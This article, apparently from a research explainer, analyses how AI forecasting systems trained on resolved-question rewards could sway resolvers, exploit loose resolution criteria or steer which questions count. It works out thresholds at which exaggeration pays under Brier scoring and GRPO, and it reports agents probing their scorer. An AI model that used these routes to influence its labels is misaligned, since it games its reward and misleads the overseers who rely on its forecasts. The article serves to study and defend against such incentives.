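# Manipulation of Resolvers, Resolution Criteria and Question Choice in AI Systems Rewarded by Outcomes

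## How a resolved question becomes a reward

A forecasting question asks about a future event and names a date by which the answer should be known. AI developers use such questions to train and test systems, mostly large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text themselves. The system answers with a probability. Once the date has passed, a person or a program records the outcome, and a formula compares that record with the probability to calculate the system's reward. In this form of training, called reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the model so that answers with higher rewards become more likely.

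The *label* of a question is its recorded outcome, which can be yes, no, or a value. The *resolver* is whoever or whatever decides the label, such as a person, a committee, a program, or another language model. An *outcome-based reward* depends on the label alone, not on the reasoning behind the system's answer. It rewards the system according to what the resolver records, which usually matches what happened but sometimes does not. A system can therefore gain by learning more about the world, but also by influencing the resolver, exploiting loose wording, or steering which questions count.

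### One question from start to finish

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training environment that runs the whole chain every day without human help. One example question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85 °F. The *question proposer* is the person or system that writes or selects the questions. FutureWorld's proposer is software that collects candidate events from 72 websites and fits them into templates. A language model then removes trivial questions, unsafe questions and those whose outcomes nobody could verify from public evidence. About 2,000 questions a day remain, and a sampling step keeps 500, balanced across subjects.

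A question also needs *resolution criteria*, the written rules that fix what counts as yes, by which source and by what date. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats these rules as part of the question itself. The Dallas question needs them because its wording doesn't name a weather station. FutureWorld stores each question with the web page that will provide the answer, and that page determines which thermometer counts. The page is the *evidence source*, the source the resolver relies on.

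At eight in the evening the system receives the day's questions, runs at least one web search for each, and states a probability. The environment stores each answer with the searches that led to it. If a question is about the next day's temperature in Dallas, a website later publishes the figure. At half past eight the next evening, the resolver, a set of programs each written for a particular source, starts fetching the published results and turning them into labels. Over five days, about 36 per cent of the questions had no retrievable answer by then, because of late publication, postponement or cancellation. Han and colleagues dropped those questions from training.

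Each remaining question yields a score, which the trainer uses to update the model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) describes the usual method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model produces several answers to the same question (four in FutureWorld), the trainer compares their rewards, and the update makes the better-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely. The update applies to the whole path to the answer, including the search queries. This step does not check why an answer scored well, so the model learns whatever produced the high score, whether that was good research or something else.

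Other projects change individual steps in this process. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a *prediction market*, where people trade contracts that pay according to how a question resolves. Those questions had already resolved, so the model's answers could not affect the labels, whereas FutureWorld trains live on outcomes still to come. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, also describes training on past events, but a language model wrote its questions. There were about 10,000, all asking whether an event would happen before a given date.

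### The Brier loss

All three of these projects score answers with the *Brier loss*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the label (1 for yes, 0 for no). Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau proposed it for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). A lower loss is better, so trainers use its negative as the reward. A system that says 0.8 loses 0.04 if the label is yes and 0.64 if it is no. A forecaster with no skill who always says 0.5 loses 0.25 each time.

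The formula has a property that a simpler one, such as the plain distance between answer and label, lacks. Let $p$ be the probability that the label will be yes, and let $x$ be the answer. The expected loss is

$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = (x-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Only the first term on the right depends on the answer, and it is zero when $x = p$, so a system that knows the probability does best to state it. If $p = 0.6$, the average penalty is 0.24 for answering 0.6, 0.28 for answering 0.8, and 0.40 for answering 1.

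Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a scoring rule as *proper* if stating one's true probability yields the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if no other answer does as well. The Brier loss and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Mantic tried both scores and found training steadier with the Brier loss, possibly because it has an upper limit.

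The second term, $p(1-p)$, is the loss that remains when the answer is honest. It is 0.25 at even odds, 0.09 at $p = 0.9$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Only a change of question can lower it, however skilled the system is at answering, so an honest system's average score depends heavily on which questions the proposer chooses.

A proper scoring rule gives the correct probability the best score on average, but not on every question. In Levy's example, the question is whether a die will land on six. The correct answer is 1/6, but when the die does land on six, that answer loses 0.69 and "certainly" loses nothing. Over many rolls, the correct answer loses an average of 0.14, compared with 0.83 for "certainly". Training on outcomes therefore needs many questions, and a few lucky labels are weak evidence about a system.

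The update can also undermine a good scoring rule. Standard GRPO divides the rewards for each question by their spread. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that this division can shift the probability that training aims at, even when the score is strictly proper. In the experiments by Turtel and colleagues, a model trained with the division and no further safeguards put 39.3 per cent of its answers below 10 or above 90 per cent, often at exactly 0 or 100 per cent. Without the division, the share was 7.9 per cent. Auditors should therefore keep in mind that the update can produce very confident answers even when the system has not influenced any label.

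The argument for honesty assumes that the answer does not affect the label. The calculation above held $p$ fixed while $x$ varied. If $p$ changes with $x$, stating one's true probability may no longer be the best policy. Ye and colleagues include a condition of this kind in their proof, and *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) tries to enforce it by design with a "counterfactual oracle", which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Brier worried about the scheme's effect on the forecaster. A biographical page of the IMSC, a series of meetings on statistical climatology, quotes his demand that a verification scheme "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". A proper scoring rule does not solve the further problem of a forecaster who can influence the scheme.

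### Why developers use such rewards

The main attraction of rewarding outcomes is that nobody has to read and grade the system's reasoning, so a trainer can use as many questions as are available. The alternative is to have people or another model mark each answer against a list of desirable features, but Han and colleagues object that such marks are only a proxy for the real aim of being right. Outcomes also depend on facts that the developer does not control. Forecasting also allows automatic checking outside mathematics and programming, where most of it takes place, because, as Levy points out, a question about the future has no answer when the system replies but will have one later.

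The method also improves forecasts, at least as measured by the kind of score used in training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of one model trained under different scoring rules, and every trained version had a lower Brier loss than the original on 965 questions kept out of training. Turtel and colleagues' best model, with 14 billion parameters, had a Brier loss of 0.190 on 1,265 Polymarket questions, against 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. The market's prices were more accurate than both, at 0.151.

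Levy is less convinced that raw outcomes are the best training signal. He got better results by training on current market prices than on final results, because a price is already a probability and is less affected by luck. Training on prices still depends on labels, since traders earn money when the question resolves in their favour, and the price therefore reflects what they expect the resolver to decide. The experimenters also measured each of the successes against labels, so a system that had become better at predicting errors in the labels would have shown the same kind of gain.

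### The event and the label

Han and colleagues define their label as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, but their environment stores whatever the program for that source retrieves. Xu and colleagues define the thing to predict more carefully, as an "affirmative resolution". The difference between an event and its recorded resolution will seldom matter for the temperature in Dallas, but it matters more for questions such as whether a government has "recognised" a rebel authority or whether a product has "launched".

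A short formula shows how much. Let $q$ be the probability of the event. Let $a$ be the rate at which the resolver says yes when the event did not happen, and $b$ the rate at which it says no when the event did happen. A yes can arise in two ways: the event happens and the resolver gets it right, with probability $(1-b)q$, or the event does not happen and the resolver gets it wrong, with probability $a(1-q)$. Added together, these give the probability $r$ of a yes label:

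$$r = a + (1 - a - b)\,q.$$

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove the same relation for machine learning from faulty labels in general, and let $a$ and $b$ differ from case to case. They require $a + b < 1$. At $a + b = 1$ the term with $q$ disappears, so the label carries no information about the event.

With $q = 0.6$ and $a = b = 0.05$, $r$ is 0.59. The Brier loss is computed from the label, so the best-scoring answer is 0.59, not the true probability of 0.6. This gap is trivial, since answering 0.6 adds only 0.0001 to the average loss. The gap grows for rare events. If $q$ is 0.02 and the resolver errs at the same rates, $r$ is 0.068, and a system trained for long enough on such questions will learn to state more than three times the true probability. One-sided errors do more damage. With $q = 0.6$, a resolver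 that never misses a real event but resolves a fifth of the non-events as yes makes $r$ 0.68.

A system that answers 0.59 here has learnt to forecast the resolver, errors included, which is what it is rewarded for. It has not manipulated anyone. Anyone who knows $a$ and $b$ can calculate $q$ from $r$, and rewards can be corrected in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies automatic checkers that sometimes accept wrong answers and reject right ones. It describes them by two error rates, which correspond to $a$ and $b$, and uses these rates in two corrections to the training signal. Both corrections improved results in its tests on reasoning tasks.

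Such repairs treat the errors as a property of the checker that one can estimate. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) lists human error, ambiguity and faulty pipelines among the ordinary causes of wrong labels, and adds deliberate manipulation. Manipulation affects the formula differently from the other causes because, if the system's own answer can change $a$ or $b$, an earlier estimate no longer describes the current labels.

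### Where an answer can act

The system can influence the resolver, which changes $a$ and $b$ in the formula but not $q$. Similarly, a homeowner who tells the valuer what price she expects may get a valuation close to it, even though the house hasn't changed. Suppose the system answers 0.8 and attaches an argument so persuasive that the resolver now says yes to half of all non-events and never misses a real event. With $q = 0.6$ as before, $r$ rises from 0.59 to 0.8. The answer 0.8 is then perfectly calibrated to the label, and the expected loss falls from 0.24 to 0.16, although the system knows no more about the event than before. The system can also produce this effect indirectly, by altering the evidence source that the resolver consults.

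A system can exploit ambiguity in the resolution criteria even when the resolver is careful and impartial. Suppose a builder promises to finish a kitchen by Friday. On Friday the stove works but the walls are bare plaster, and he maintains that "finished" means one can cook in it. Nobody has lied about the state of the kitchen, but the meaning of "finished" is in dispute. Similarly, a system can gain by answering according to the reading most likely to prevail, regardless of what the person who asked meant, or by arguing in its answer for the reading that would make it right.

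Choosing the questions can raise a system's reward even when every label is correct, just as a student gets a better mark by picking which five of ten homework problems the teacher marks. An honest forecast of an event with probability $p$ has an expected penalty of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0475 at 95 per cent. The average over two such questions is about 0.15, and it drops to 0.0475 if the harder one is removed. A system that influences what the question proposer writes can steer it towards easy questions. A system can also remove a hard question afterwards by securing its *annulment*, a declaration that the question is void and earns no score.

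An answer can also make the predicted event happen, as when a forecast that a share will rise leads investors to bid up its price. This fourth route is a different subject because the label it produces is true.

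## Checking whether a training setup rewards influence on the label

Training rewards influence on the label only when three conditions hold, which a developer can check in order. First, the answer must have a path to the resolver, the evidence source or the question proposer before the label is final. Second, the label must depend on the answer. Third, the training update must credit the answer for its effect on the label. If any condition fails, the reward does not teach the system to influence labels, even if the system could sway its resolver.

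The path is the easiest to check, because a developer can trace it on paper, following each answer from the moment the system writes it. Indirect paths count too, since a resolver who never opens the system's log may still read a newspaper article that quotes its forecast, and a search tool that can also post comments lets the system alter the page the resolver relies on. Timing also matters, because where anyone can open a *dispute* (a formal challenge to a proposed label), the label can still change until the dispute period ends.

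Measuring how the label responds to the AI's answer requires an experiment. A developer can show resolvers different, randomly chosen answers to the same question and compare how often they say yes. This tests whether the error rates $a$ and $b$ in the formula $r = a + (1-a-b)q$ depend on the answer $x$, which would make the probability of a yes label a function $r(x)$. If resolvers say yes equally often, that rules out influence only for the answers tested. A resolver who ignores a bare number may still be persuaded by a well-written argument, and training keeps producing answers that nobody has tested.

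Whether training rewards influence on the label depends on how the trainer uses the score. One method treats the label $y$ as fixed and moves the stated probability $x$ towards it, as in training an image classifier. The slope of the Brier loss is then $2(x-y)$, which on average pulls $x$ towards $r(x)$, whatever the value of $r(x)$. This calculation leaves out any effect of the answer on the label. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, reinforces a high-scoring answer even if it scored well by moving the label. However, GRPO scores each question separately, so it does not reward an answer for making later questions easier.

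### Questions that resolved before training

Turtel and colleagues trained their model on Polymarket questions that had already resolved, so it had no path to influence the labels and the other two checks are unnecessary. The model did not search the web. For each question, the experimenters picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close and put news headlines from before that date in the prompt. A second experiment added 100,000 automatically generated questions, which also came with answers. Mantic's training had no such path either. According to Han and colleagues, a 120-billion-parameter model answered historical questions, and the research for each answer was complete before training began.

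Fixed labels have a different problem, because information can flow from the label to the answer. A misdated headline may reveal the outcome, so Turtel and colleagues had another model check their test questions for such leaks and removed the questions it flagged. They also showed each training question only once, in chronological order, because a model that sees a question again after learning its outcome can remember the outcome. Live questions avoid this problem because nobody knows the outcome yet, which Han and colleagues give as one reason for using them. But a developer who switches to live questions to prevent leaks loses the guarantee that the labels cannot change.

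The guarantee also covers only that training run. If the developer later deploys the model and trains it further on its published forecasts, the labels are new and someone has to trace the paths again.

### What AlphaBet's proof takes for granted

AlphaBet also trains on resolved questions, drawn from 1,028 Polymarket events. For each of several dates before an event closed, the system searches a news archive that stops at that date and then states its probabilities. Ye and colleagues prove that the training objective is proper, which may look like a general assurance that the reward encourages honesty.

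For a yes-or-no question under the Brier loss, the proof comes down to three probabilities. Let $u$ be the probability of a yes given everything in the archive, $v$ the probability given only what the system found there, and $x$ its answer. Let $J$ be the system's expected score and $J^*$ the score it would get by always answering $u$. Then

$$J^* - J = \mathbb{E}\big[(u-v)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(v-x)^2\big].$$

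The first term is what the system loses by missing evidence, and the second is what it loses by misreporting the evidence it has. Both are zero only for a system that finds everything relevant and reports it honestly. If $J^*$ is fixed, the system can raise its score only by shrinking the sum of the two terms.

Ye and colleagues state in their appendix that $J^*$ stays the same because the distribution of outcomes does not depend on how the system forecasts. But a system that can influence the label can raise $J^*$. In the earlier example, persuading the resolver raised $r$ from 0.59 to 0.8, which lifts the best possible score from −0.242 to −0.16. If the system then misreports by answering 0.9, its score drops by 0.01 to −0.17, still far better than the −0.242 it would get from honest reporting without persuasion.

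The proof also requires that the answer carry no information about the outcome beyond what the question and the evidence found already provide. This condition would fail in the same situation. If a resolver reads the answers and leans towards them, yes labels will be more common after an answer of 0.9 than after 0.6, even when the evidence was identical.

Both conditions are reasonable for Ye and colleagues' training, since their events had already resolved. They would need checking if someone used the same reward on live questions. AlphaBet's schedule of repeated forecasts would then matter too. Every forecast of an event is scored against the same label, so an early forecast that moved the label would help all the later ones. But the update gives each forecast only its own score, so the early forecast would get no credit for helping them.

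### FutureWorld's live questions

FutureWorld's questions are still open when the system answers them, so the system could in principle influence the labels. The resolvers, which are the programs that look up the outcomes, work from a stored record of each question. Han and colleagues list what the record provides, including the source's name and address, the expected time of resolution and details specific to the source. The list does not include the system's probability, and no step they describe passes it to the resolvers. They don't state that the resolvers cannot see the system's answers, but the flow of data implies it.

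The other paths also look closed. The system's only tool is a Google search interface, which can read pages but not edit them. The question proposer draws only on the source websites, and its filtering model judges only each question and its description. Some questions drop out because no label arrives in time, but this affects only which questions count and doesn't change any label.

If a path did exist, the update would reward the system for using it, because GRPO reinforces whatever scored well. FutureWorld's protection therefore depends entirely on where the answer goes. A developer might replace the lookup program with a language model that reads the forecast and may defer to it, or might give the search tool permission to post. Either change would leave the reward formula the same, but the formula would then reward influence on the label.

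### Answers that the resolver can read

Suppose a company publishes its system's forecasts every day, people or language models later decide the labels, and the company trains the system on the results. Resolvers can read the forecasts directly or in news reports. Question writers can read them too, which may change the questions the system receives. A forecaster that publishes nothing could still influence the label by trading, because a real order moves the price and a resolver may look at the price. Turtel and colleagues estimated that one-share bets on their test questions would have earned 52 dollars, but the bets were hypothetical and used recorded prices, so they could not have affected prices.

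The company then has to measure how much credit training gives to influence on the label, which depends on details the company may never have thought of as safety measures. If the system publishes one answer per question and the trainer compares its reward with the usual reward for such questions, influence gets full credit. If the system produces several answers, publishes one and has all of them scored on the same label, influence gets less. Freezing the model prevents updates, but a manager who runs five versions and keeps the one with the best record still selects for whatever produced that record, including any influence on the label. The field has no standard method for this situation. Xu and colleagues list handling feedback between deployed forecasts and outcomes as a task for future research.

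### When influence pays

The earlier example, with $q = 0.6$ and $a = b = 0.05$, shows how far a resolver would have to move before exaggeration paid. The honest answer, in the sense of the label's true probability, is 0.59 and costs 0.242 on average. Now the system answers 0.9 and the resolver reads it. A yes label costs 0.01 and a no label 0.81, so the expected loss is

$$0.01\,r + 0.81\,(1-r) = 0.81 - 0.8\,r.$$

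This is lower than 0.242 only if $r$ exceeds about 0.71. If $b$ stays at 0.05, then $r = 0.57 + 0.4a$, so $a$ has to exceed 0.35, which means the resolver must wrongly say yes in more than 35 per cent of the cases where the event did not happen, seven times the usual rate. Below that rate, answering 0.9 scores worse than answering honestly.

That calculation gives each answer its own label. The threshold is higher when GRPO compares several attempts on a shared label, because the interference also improves the honest attempts' scores. Suppose one attempt gives 0.9, the others give 0.59, and the label responds to the 0.9. The exaggerated answer beats the others on average only if $r$ is closer to 0.9 than to 0.59, that is, above the midpoint of 0.745, which requires $a$ to be about 0.44. At $r = 0.745$ every attempt loses 0.214 on average, less than an honest answer loses without interference.

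Standard GRPO removes this extra protection because it divides by the spread of rewards. With one attempt at 0.9 and three at 0.59, the division gives the exaggerated answer an advantage of about 1.73 after every yes and an equal penalty after every no, however far apart the two answers are. The probability of a yes needed to favour 0.9 then falls to 0.5. Since 0.59 is already above that, the update favours 0.9 on average even when the resolver has never seen an answer.

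A jump from 0.59 to 0.9 is a crude kind of exaggeration, and a system might shade its answers instead. Suppose the resolver leans towards whatever the system says, by a fraction $k$ of the distance:

$$r(x) = 0.59 + k\,(x - 0.59).$$

For small $k$, the expected loss is lowest at $x = 0.59 + 0.09k/(1-2k)$. This expression reaches 1 when $k$ is about 0.45, and from that point on the best answer is $x = 1$.

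| Lean $k$ | Best-scoring answer | Probability of a yes label | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.242 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.242 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.241 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.240 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.235 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.205 |

So the 35 per cent threshold applies only to the jump to 0.9. Any lean makes some exaggeration worthwhile, although for a slight lean the distortion and the gain are both tiny. The distortion then grows quickly, and between $k = 0.3$ and $k = 0.5$ the best answer goes from mild overstatement to complete certainty.

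### Why a better scoring rule does not solve the problem

The table uses the Brier loss and one simple kind of resolver, but the problem is general. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study a forecaster whose predictions affect the outcomes on which it is scored, with cases such as share prices in mind. Their proofs use only how the probability of the scored result depends on the answer, so they apply equally to a resolver who leans. They count an answer as honest if it equals the probability of that result once the forecaster has given the answer, and they call such an answer a *fixed point*.

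They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are situations with exactly one honest answer in which a dishonest one scores better. Suppose first that a resolver copies the system's answer exactly, saying yes 30 per cent of the time after an answer of 0.3. Every answer is then honest, but 0 and 1 score best because they minimise the expected Brier loss $x(1-x)$. If the copying is slightly imperfect, with $k = 0.9$ in the formula above, the only honest answer is 0.59, which has an expected loss of 0.242. Answering 1 makes a yes label 95.9 per cent likely and has an expected loss of only 0.041. The greater certainty about the label lowers the loss by much more than the slight dishonesty raises it.

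Oesterheld and colleagues also show that if the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring answer is almost never honest, leaving aside answers of exactly 0 or 1. The exceptions are coincidences, such as an honest answer of exactly one half under the Brier loss. For yes-or-no questions under that loss, they show that the gap between the best-scoring answer and the resulting probability is at most $k$ times the answer's distance from one half, so with $k = 0.2$ it is at most ten percentage points. They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes and random linear responses, and found an average error of 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities. Because the responses were invented, the simulation shows how error depends on influence but not how much influence a real resolver allows.

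Changing the scoring rule only partly solves the problem. If a question has two outcomes and the developer knows a limit on the response, some rules can keep the error as small as desired. They do this by making the penalty for the same mistake grow exponentially from one part of the probability scale to another, so a model trained this way could become much worse at forecasting where the penalty is small. With three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

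They have more success with credit assignment. Training leads to honest answers under suitable conditions if the trainer holds the outcome probabilities fixed while improving the answer, as in the method that nudges $x$ towards a given label. They get a similar result for a prediction market in which each trader has little weight. GRPO on a shared label comes close to this market case when the group is large and no single attempt moves the label much.

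Removing the credit for influencing the label takes away the reason to exaggerate, but the labels can still drift. One of the paper's examples is a bank run whose probability depends on a published forecast, with honest answers at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose the trainer repeatedly resets the forecast to the probability it has just produced. Under the example's response function, a forecast that starts slightly above 0.6 climbs to 0.9, and one that starts slightly below sinks to 0.1. A resolver who responded to forecasts in the same way would end up recording yes either 90 or 10 per cent of the time for an event whose own probability stayed at 0.6. The expected Brier loss would fall from 0.24 to 0.09, and the forecasts would look perfectly calibrated. To prevent this, the developer has to block the forecast from reaching the resolver or make the resolver stop responding to it.

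### Selection or intention

Alignment researchers have long debated, mostly in online forums, what kind of system would exploit a training setup that rewards influence on the label. Their usual example is a prediction that makes itself come true, but the arguments apply equally to a system that sways the resolver.

On one view, a system can learn to influence its labels without intending to. Training keeps whatever scores well, so if a confident tone happens to bring in more yes labels, the system keeps using it. Influence can also build up without any search for it. If someone often does what a system predicts, his behaviour becomes more regular, the system learns the regularity, and its next predictions fit him even better.

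Others argue that an ordinary predictor has no reason to look for answers that would make themselves true. It may represent itself as just another object in the world, and it doesn't know its answer until it has worked it out. To steer the label deliberately, it would have to recognise the answer as its own and compare the consequences of different answers, which is planning. Critics reply that a rough model of itself is enough for the predictor to do this. They add that training favours compact models, which might use the same machinery to predict and to represent themselves. Defenders answer that this preference matters only if the training data contain information about the system.

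Specifying the training setup removes much of the disagreement. Selection can produce influence only if path, response and credit were all present during training, so the three checks work well for influence that arises this way. They offer less protection against a system that plans. Such a system might train only on resolved questions, come to aim at good scores in general, and first encounter a resolver it can sway after deployment. It could then work out that influencing the resolver would help, even though nothing in its training rewarded influence.

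Selection also needs enough labels to detect the gain. As a rough guide, suppose every question is like the one above and each answer gets its own label. If answering 0.9 raised $r$ to 0.8, the advantage would reach two standard errors with about 85 labels for each kind of answer. With a lean of $k = 0.2$, where the best answer is 0.62, it would take about 300,000 for each. FutureWorld obtains roughly 320 labels a day, so if these were split between two kinds of answer, the larger effect would show within a day and the smaller one after about five years. Blind selection is therefore likely to find gross persuasion and miss slight shading. A system that plans could notice the slight lean by reading about the resolver.

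There is no known published case of a forecaster learning, through training on outcomes, to influence its own resolver. This is only weak reassurance, because the training runs described here could hardly have produced one. Mantic, Turtel and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues all used questions that had already resolved, and FutureWorld's lookup programs have no apparent way of reading the forecaster's answers. Outside forecasting, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the AI agents involved in an incident that July seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their scorer worked.

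## Choosing which questions are asked and counted

Four arrangements can let a system affect which questions count towards its average score. A developer may let the system write its own questions, as several recent projects in mathematics and programming do. In a chat service, a user often asks something that the last answer suggested, so a reply can affect how hard the next question is. A developer who trains a filter to select good questions may judge them by the system's past scores. Trainers also usually leave out questions they can't find a label for, and these may differ from the rest.

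Whether training rewards an easier mix of questions depends on what the trainer compares. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so a model that only answers gains nothing from facing an easy one. A model that proposes questions does gain if its reward is the average score. So does a filter that learns from scores, or a model version that a manager keeps because its record looks best.

### What raw and relative scores reward

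An honest forecaster incurs some raw Brier loss even on an easy question. But if the forecaster's answer decides the label, it can answer 1, which makes the label yes and the loss zero. A proposer trained on raw loss would therefore favour easy questions and, even more, questions whose label the forecaster's answer decides. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a category of "self-resolving" questions, whose resolution depends partly on what its users predict. A reader's comment under the online post *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* mentions at least one case of manipulation there.

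The usual repair is to compare the system with a baseline $B$, such as a market price or another forecaster's probability, and to reward the reduction in loss. If the label is $y$ and the answer is $x$, the expected gain is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(B-y)^2-(x-y)^2\big]=(B-p)^2-(x-p)^2.$$

An honest answer, $x=p$, earns $(B-p)^2$. The unavoidable loss $p(1-p)$ has cancelled out, and with it the reward for questions that everyone finds easy.

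| Question | True probability $p$ | Baseline $B$ | Raw loss | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, baseline agrees | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Easy, baseline agrees | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Easy, baseline ignorant | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.0475 | 0.2025 |
| Answer makes the label yes | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Answer makes the label yes, baseline expects no | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.9025 |

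Under relative scoring, the most attractive questions are still those that the system's answer decides, but among these the system now prefers the ones where it can bring about an unlikely outcome. The raw loss is the same whether the outcome it causes was likely or unlikely, while a score measured against a baseline is best when the baseline gave that outcome a low probability. *Real-Life Examples* describes the same incentive in prediction markets, where a trader who can change an outcome does best to bet on something improbable and then cause it.

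The repair also depends on a good baseline. If $B$ is always 0.5, the gain is $(0.5-p)^2 = 0.25-p(1-p)$, which is a constant minus the raw loss, so easy questions attract the proposer as much as before. A market price is better informed, but people can move it. Before Michigan's 2018 Senate race, an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow. On PredictIt, a political betting site, the price of a Stabenow victory fell from 78 cents to 63 and ended the day at 70. The firm denied that it existed to move markets. If her real chance was 78 per cent and a developer had used the 63-cent price as the baseline, an honest forecaster's expected gain would have risen from 0 to 0.0225 without any improvement in its forecast.

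Human forecasters also choose their questions. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his studies of very accurate "superforecasters", advises forecasters to concentrate on questions where hard work is likely to help, which *Real-Life Examples* counts as learning to choose easier questions. One commenter disagrees, explaining that superforecasters who skip a question receive the group's median score for it, so they look for questions on which they have an advantage rather than easy ones. Another commenter points out that a forecasting firm can build a reputation by asking questions that look harder than they are, which corresponds to the third row of the table. These are remarks in an online discussion, not measurements, but they fit the arithmetic. Relative scoring leads a forecaster to questions on which the baseline is weak. This is useful when somebody else wrote the questions, because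 a forecast adds the most information where the baseline is weak. A forecaster that also writes the questions can raise its score by finding questions that the baseline forecasts badly.

### A chief executive decides some bets

Prediction markets offer many questions that one person can easily decide. On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call about quarterly results by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". According to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), users of Kalshi and Polymarket had bet on which words he and others would say during the call, in a market worth 84,000 dollars. Armstrong said he wanted to "make sure we get those in before the end of the call" (DL News). Some bettors thanked him, while Fortune (2025) asked whether market manipulation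 was funny.

Every label in this case was correct, because he did say the words. The problem was the choice of question, so neither stricter criteria nor a more careful resolver would have helped. Scoring forecasts against the market's baseline would have made the problem worse. If the market had given a word a 10 per cent chance, a forecaster who could get him to say it would have gained 0.81.

AI systems also get questions of this kind. The daily benchmark that Han and colleagues built alongside FutureWorld includes a question about what Google will say during its next earnings call, with 22 options from "Banana" to "Virtual Try-On". A system that can only search the web can't influence what Google says. But if Google used the same system to draft the speech, the system could choose words that settle the question, as the chief executive could. Question writers can screen for this by identifying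 who could easily settle a question alone and checking whether the system advises or writes for that person.

### When one answer leads to the next question

In a conversation, a model can influence the next question more subtly, through its answer to the current one. Suppose a user asks about an event with a 50 per cent chance, and answering 0.6 instead of 0.5 makes the user more likely to ask next about an event with a 95 per cent chance instead of another even one. The shaded answer adds 0.01 to the expected loss on the current question, while getting the easier question next lowers the expected loss there by 0.2025. If the trainer adds up the losses over the conversation, shading reduces the expected total once it raises the chance of the easier question by more than about five percentage points. Shading has no such benefit if the trainer scores each answer only on its own loss.

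In 2019, alignment researchers argued about how much protection this separate credit gives. The debate arose from a competition in which Stuart Armstrong (2019, *Contest*) offered 1,000 dollars for good questions to put to an "oracle", an AI confined to answering questions. Each oracle worked in single episodes, receiving its reward before anyone asked it another question. *Contest* explains that this was meant to remove incentives for longer-term manipulation.

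Evan Hubinger proposed letting a person ask the oracle smaller questions while working out the answer that would be used to score the oracle's main answer. Wei Dai suspected that the oracle might then answer the smaller questions in a way that made the person easier to predict. Paul Christiano replied that an oracle that optimized only its payoff on the current question would have no incentive to do so. An oracle that optimized for more than that payoff would be a problem in any design, because it could use its first answer to get an easier second question.

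Wei Dai then made a distinction that applies to all question choice. He argued that if an oracle aims to do well on a fixed distribution of inputs, manipulation in a simple sequence of questions can change which inputs arrive but can't improve performance on any given input. In Hubinger's nested design, manipulation can improve that performance, because the answers to the smaller questions feed into the judgement used to score the main answer. Christiano asked why the simple sequence was safe, since the first answer could affect both the second question and its correct answer.

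Wei Dai said he had assumed each question would come with the full history, including all earlier answers. If an earlier answer made the second question easy, the question was easy from the start when given with that history. He conceded that the assumption wasn't safe, because an oracle that escaped its confinement could give its successor a false history. But he maintained that in a simple sequence, an oracle concerned only with its current question would have no motive to do so.

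The argument holds for a system with that narrow aim, but a developer who judges systems by their average loss can still be misled. The average can fall because easy inputs have become more frequent, even if the loss on each input stays the same. Christiano also objected that showing manipulation wouldn't increase the intended reward doesn't show that training will produce a model that refrains from it. That depends on which models the training process would find.

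Hubinger found an example while trying to repair his design. To stop the oracle's runs from helping one another, he subtracted the average loss on the other questions from each question's loss. He then noticed that the subtracted term didn't depend on the answer being scored, so gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of adjusting a model, would proceed exactly as before. He concluded that gradient descent does not distinguish between a model that pursues reward in one episode and one that pursues it across many.

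### Experiments on learners that change their own inputs

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested which training methods lead a learner to exploit its influence over its own inputs. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is a change in the inputs an algorithm later receives, caused by its own behaviour. An incentive to cause this shift is "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it weren't there. They built small artificial tasks, called unit tests, in which a learner could improve its results either in the intended way or by changing its inputs.

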